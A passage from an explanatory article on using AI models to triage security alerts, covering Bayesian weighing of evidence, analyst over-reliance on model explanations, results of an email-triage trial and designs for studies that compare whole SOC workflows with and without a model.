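| The address belongs to a commercial VPN | 30% | 30% |
| A new rule forwards her email outside the company | 1% | 30% |

The VPN is equally likely with or without a theft, so it should not change the analyst's mind. The forwarding rule is 30 times as likely after a theft. If the chance of a theft was 1% beforehand, the rule raises the odds from 1:99 to 30:99, which is a chance of about 23%. A screen that shows only "benign, 0.94, commercial VPN" gives the analyst no reason to look for the forwarding rule.

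None of the experiments described here compares the two kinds of display, so they don't show whether the idea works. Research on ordinary explanations is mixed. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises studies in which explanations increased over-reliance, and others in which they reduced it when checking the answer was much easier than solving the problem alone. In security, Hahn and colleagues cite a deployed explanation tool that analysts rarely used and that did not make them more accurate.

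Showing competing explanations might also make analysts more willing to dismiss alerts about real attacks, because almost any suspicious event has a possible innocent cause and the model would always supply one. The display could also present an attacker's cover story as evidence for the innocent explanation. A fair test would randomly assign analysts to one display or the other, include both attacks the model wrongly dismissed and harmless events it wrongly flagged, and measure missed attacks, false alarms and time spent.

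*Trusting the Tool* also describes research in which people relied less on an AI when they had to decide before seeing its advice. This takes a lot of analyst time in a SOC because the analyst has to do the whole review first. It is more practical for a small audit sample or for proposals to isolate an important server.

### The whole team, with and without a model

The strongest case for using a fallible model is that analysts without one also miss attacks. Bono's control group found only 79% of the malicious emails, and only 42% of the emails they called malicious really were. They also had time to open every email, which many SOCs can't do with their alerts. The fair comparison is therefore between everything the team catches with the model and everything it catches without it:

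share of attacks caught = share opened × share recognised

On the illustrative day described earlier, analysts would open about one in ten attacks if they picked alerts at random and 65% with the model's help, but they may not recognise every attack they open. If they recognise 79% of those attacks without the model and 88% with it (the share for correctly flagged emails), they would catch about 8% of all attacks without the model and 57% with it.

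A ranking method without a language model would do equally well if it put 72% of the attacks among the first 105 alerts. These figures combine numbers from an invented SOC with results from an email trial, so they show what to measure but don't predict the outcome.

Bono's main results come closer to comparing whole workflows. When the agent was always right, analysts who reviewed only the emails it flagged found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the control group. When 20% of all emails and 80% of flagged emails were malicious, they found 3.1 times as many per minute. Most of the gain came from having fewer emails to read. But when the agent also missed 20% of the attacks, analysts using this workflow found 70% of all attacks, compared with 79% for the control group. The difference was not statistically significant after adjusting for experience, but the trial was too small to rule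 out a real loss. Bono calculated these results from separate parts of the experiment, so no analyst worked through a queue from which the agent had removed the harmless emails.

Thurner and colleagues propose a trial in which senior and junior analysts triage alerts under time pressure, with and without a model, while researchers vary the reasoning, citations and confidence the model displays. The trial would measure how well people review, but it would also have to count attacks in alerts that nobody opened to show what a SOC gains or loses overall. Ndichu and colleagues call the share of alerts without a decision the uninvestigated rate, and they recommend comparing triage systems with a simple severity ranking over many shifts.

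A suitable study would randomly assign whole shifts to one of three arrangements: the SOC's existing ranking, a model that advises on every alert, or a model that closes alerts on its own. Staffing would stay the same. Researchers would stage attacks without telling the analysts, then measure how many the team recognised, how quickly it contained them and how often it acted against the wrong target. The study would need about 170 staged attacks in each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65% in the share of attacks caught. It would need more if attacks on the same shift tend to be caught or missed together.

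Such a study would also have to run for months if the SOC manager is right about how analysts stop checking. Bono's participants used the agent for about 50 minutes on average, which is probably too short to get into that habit.
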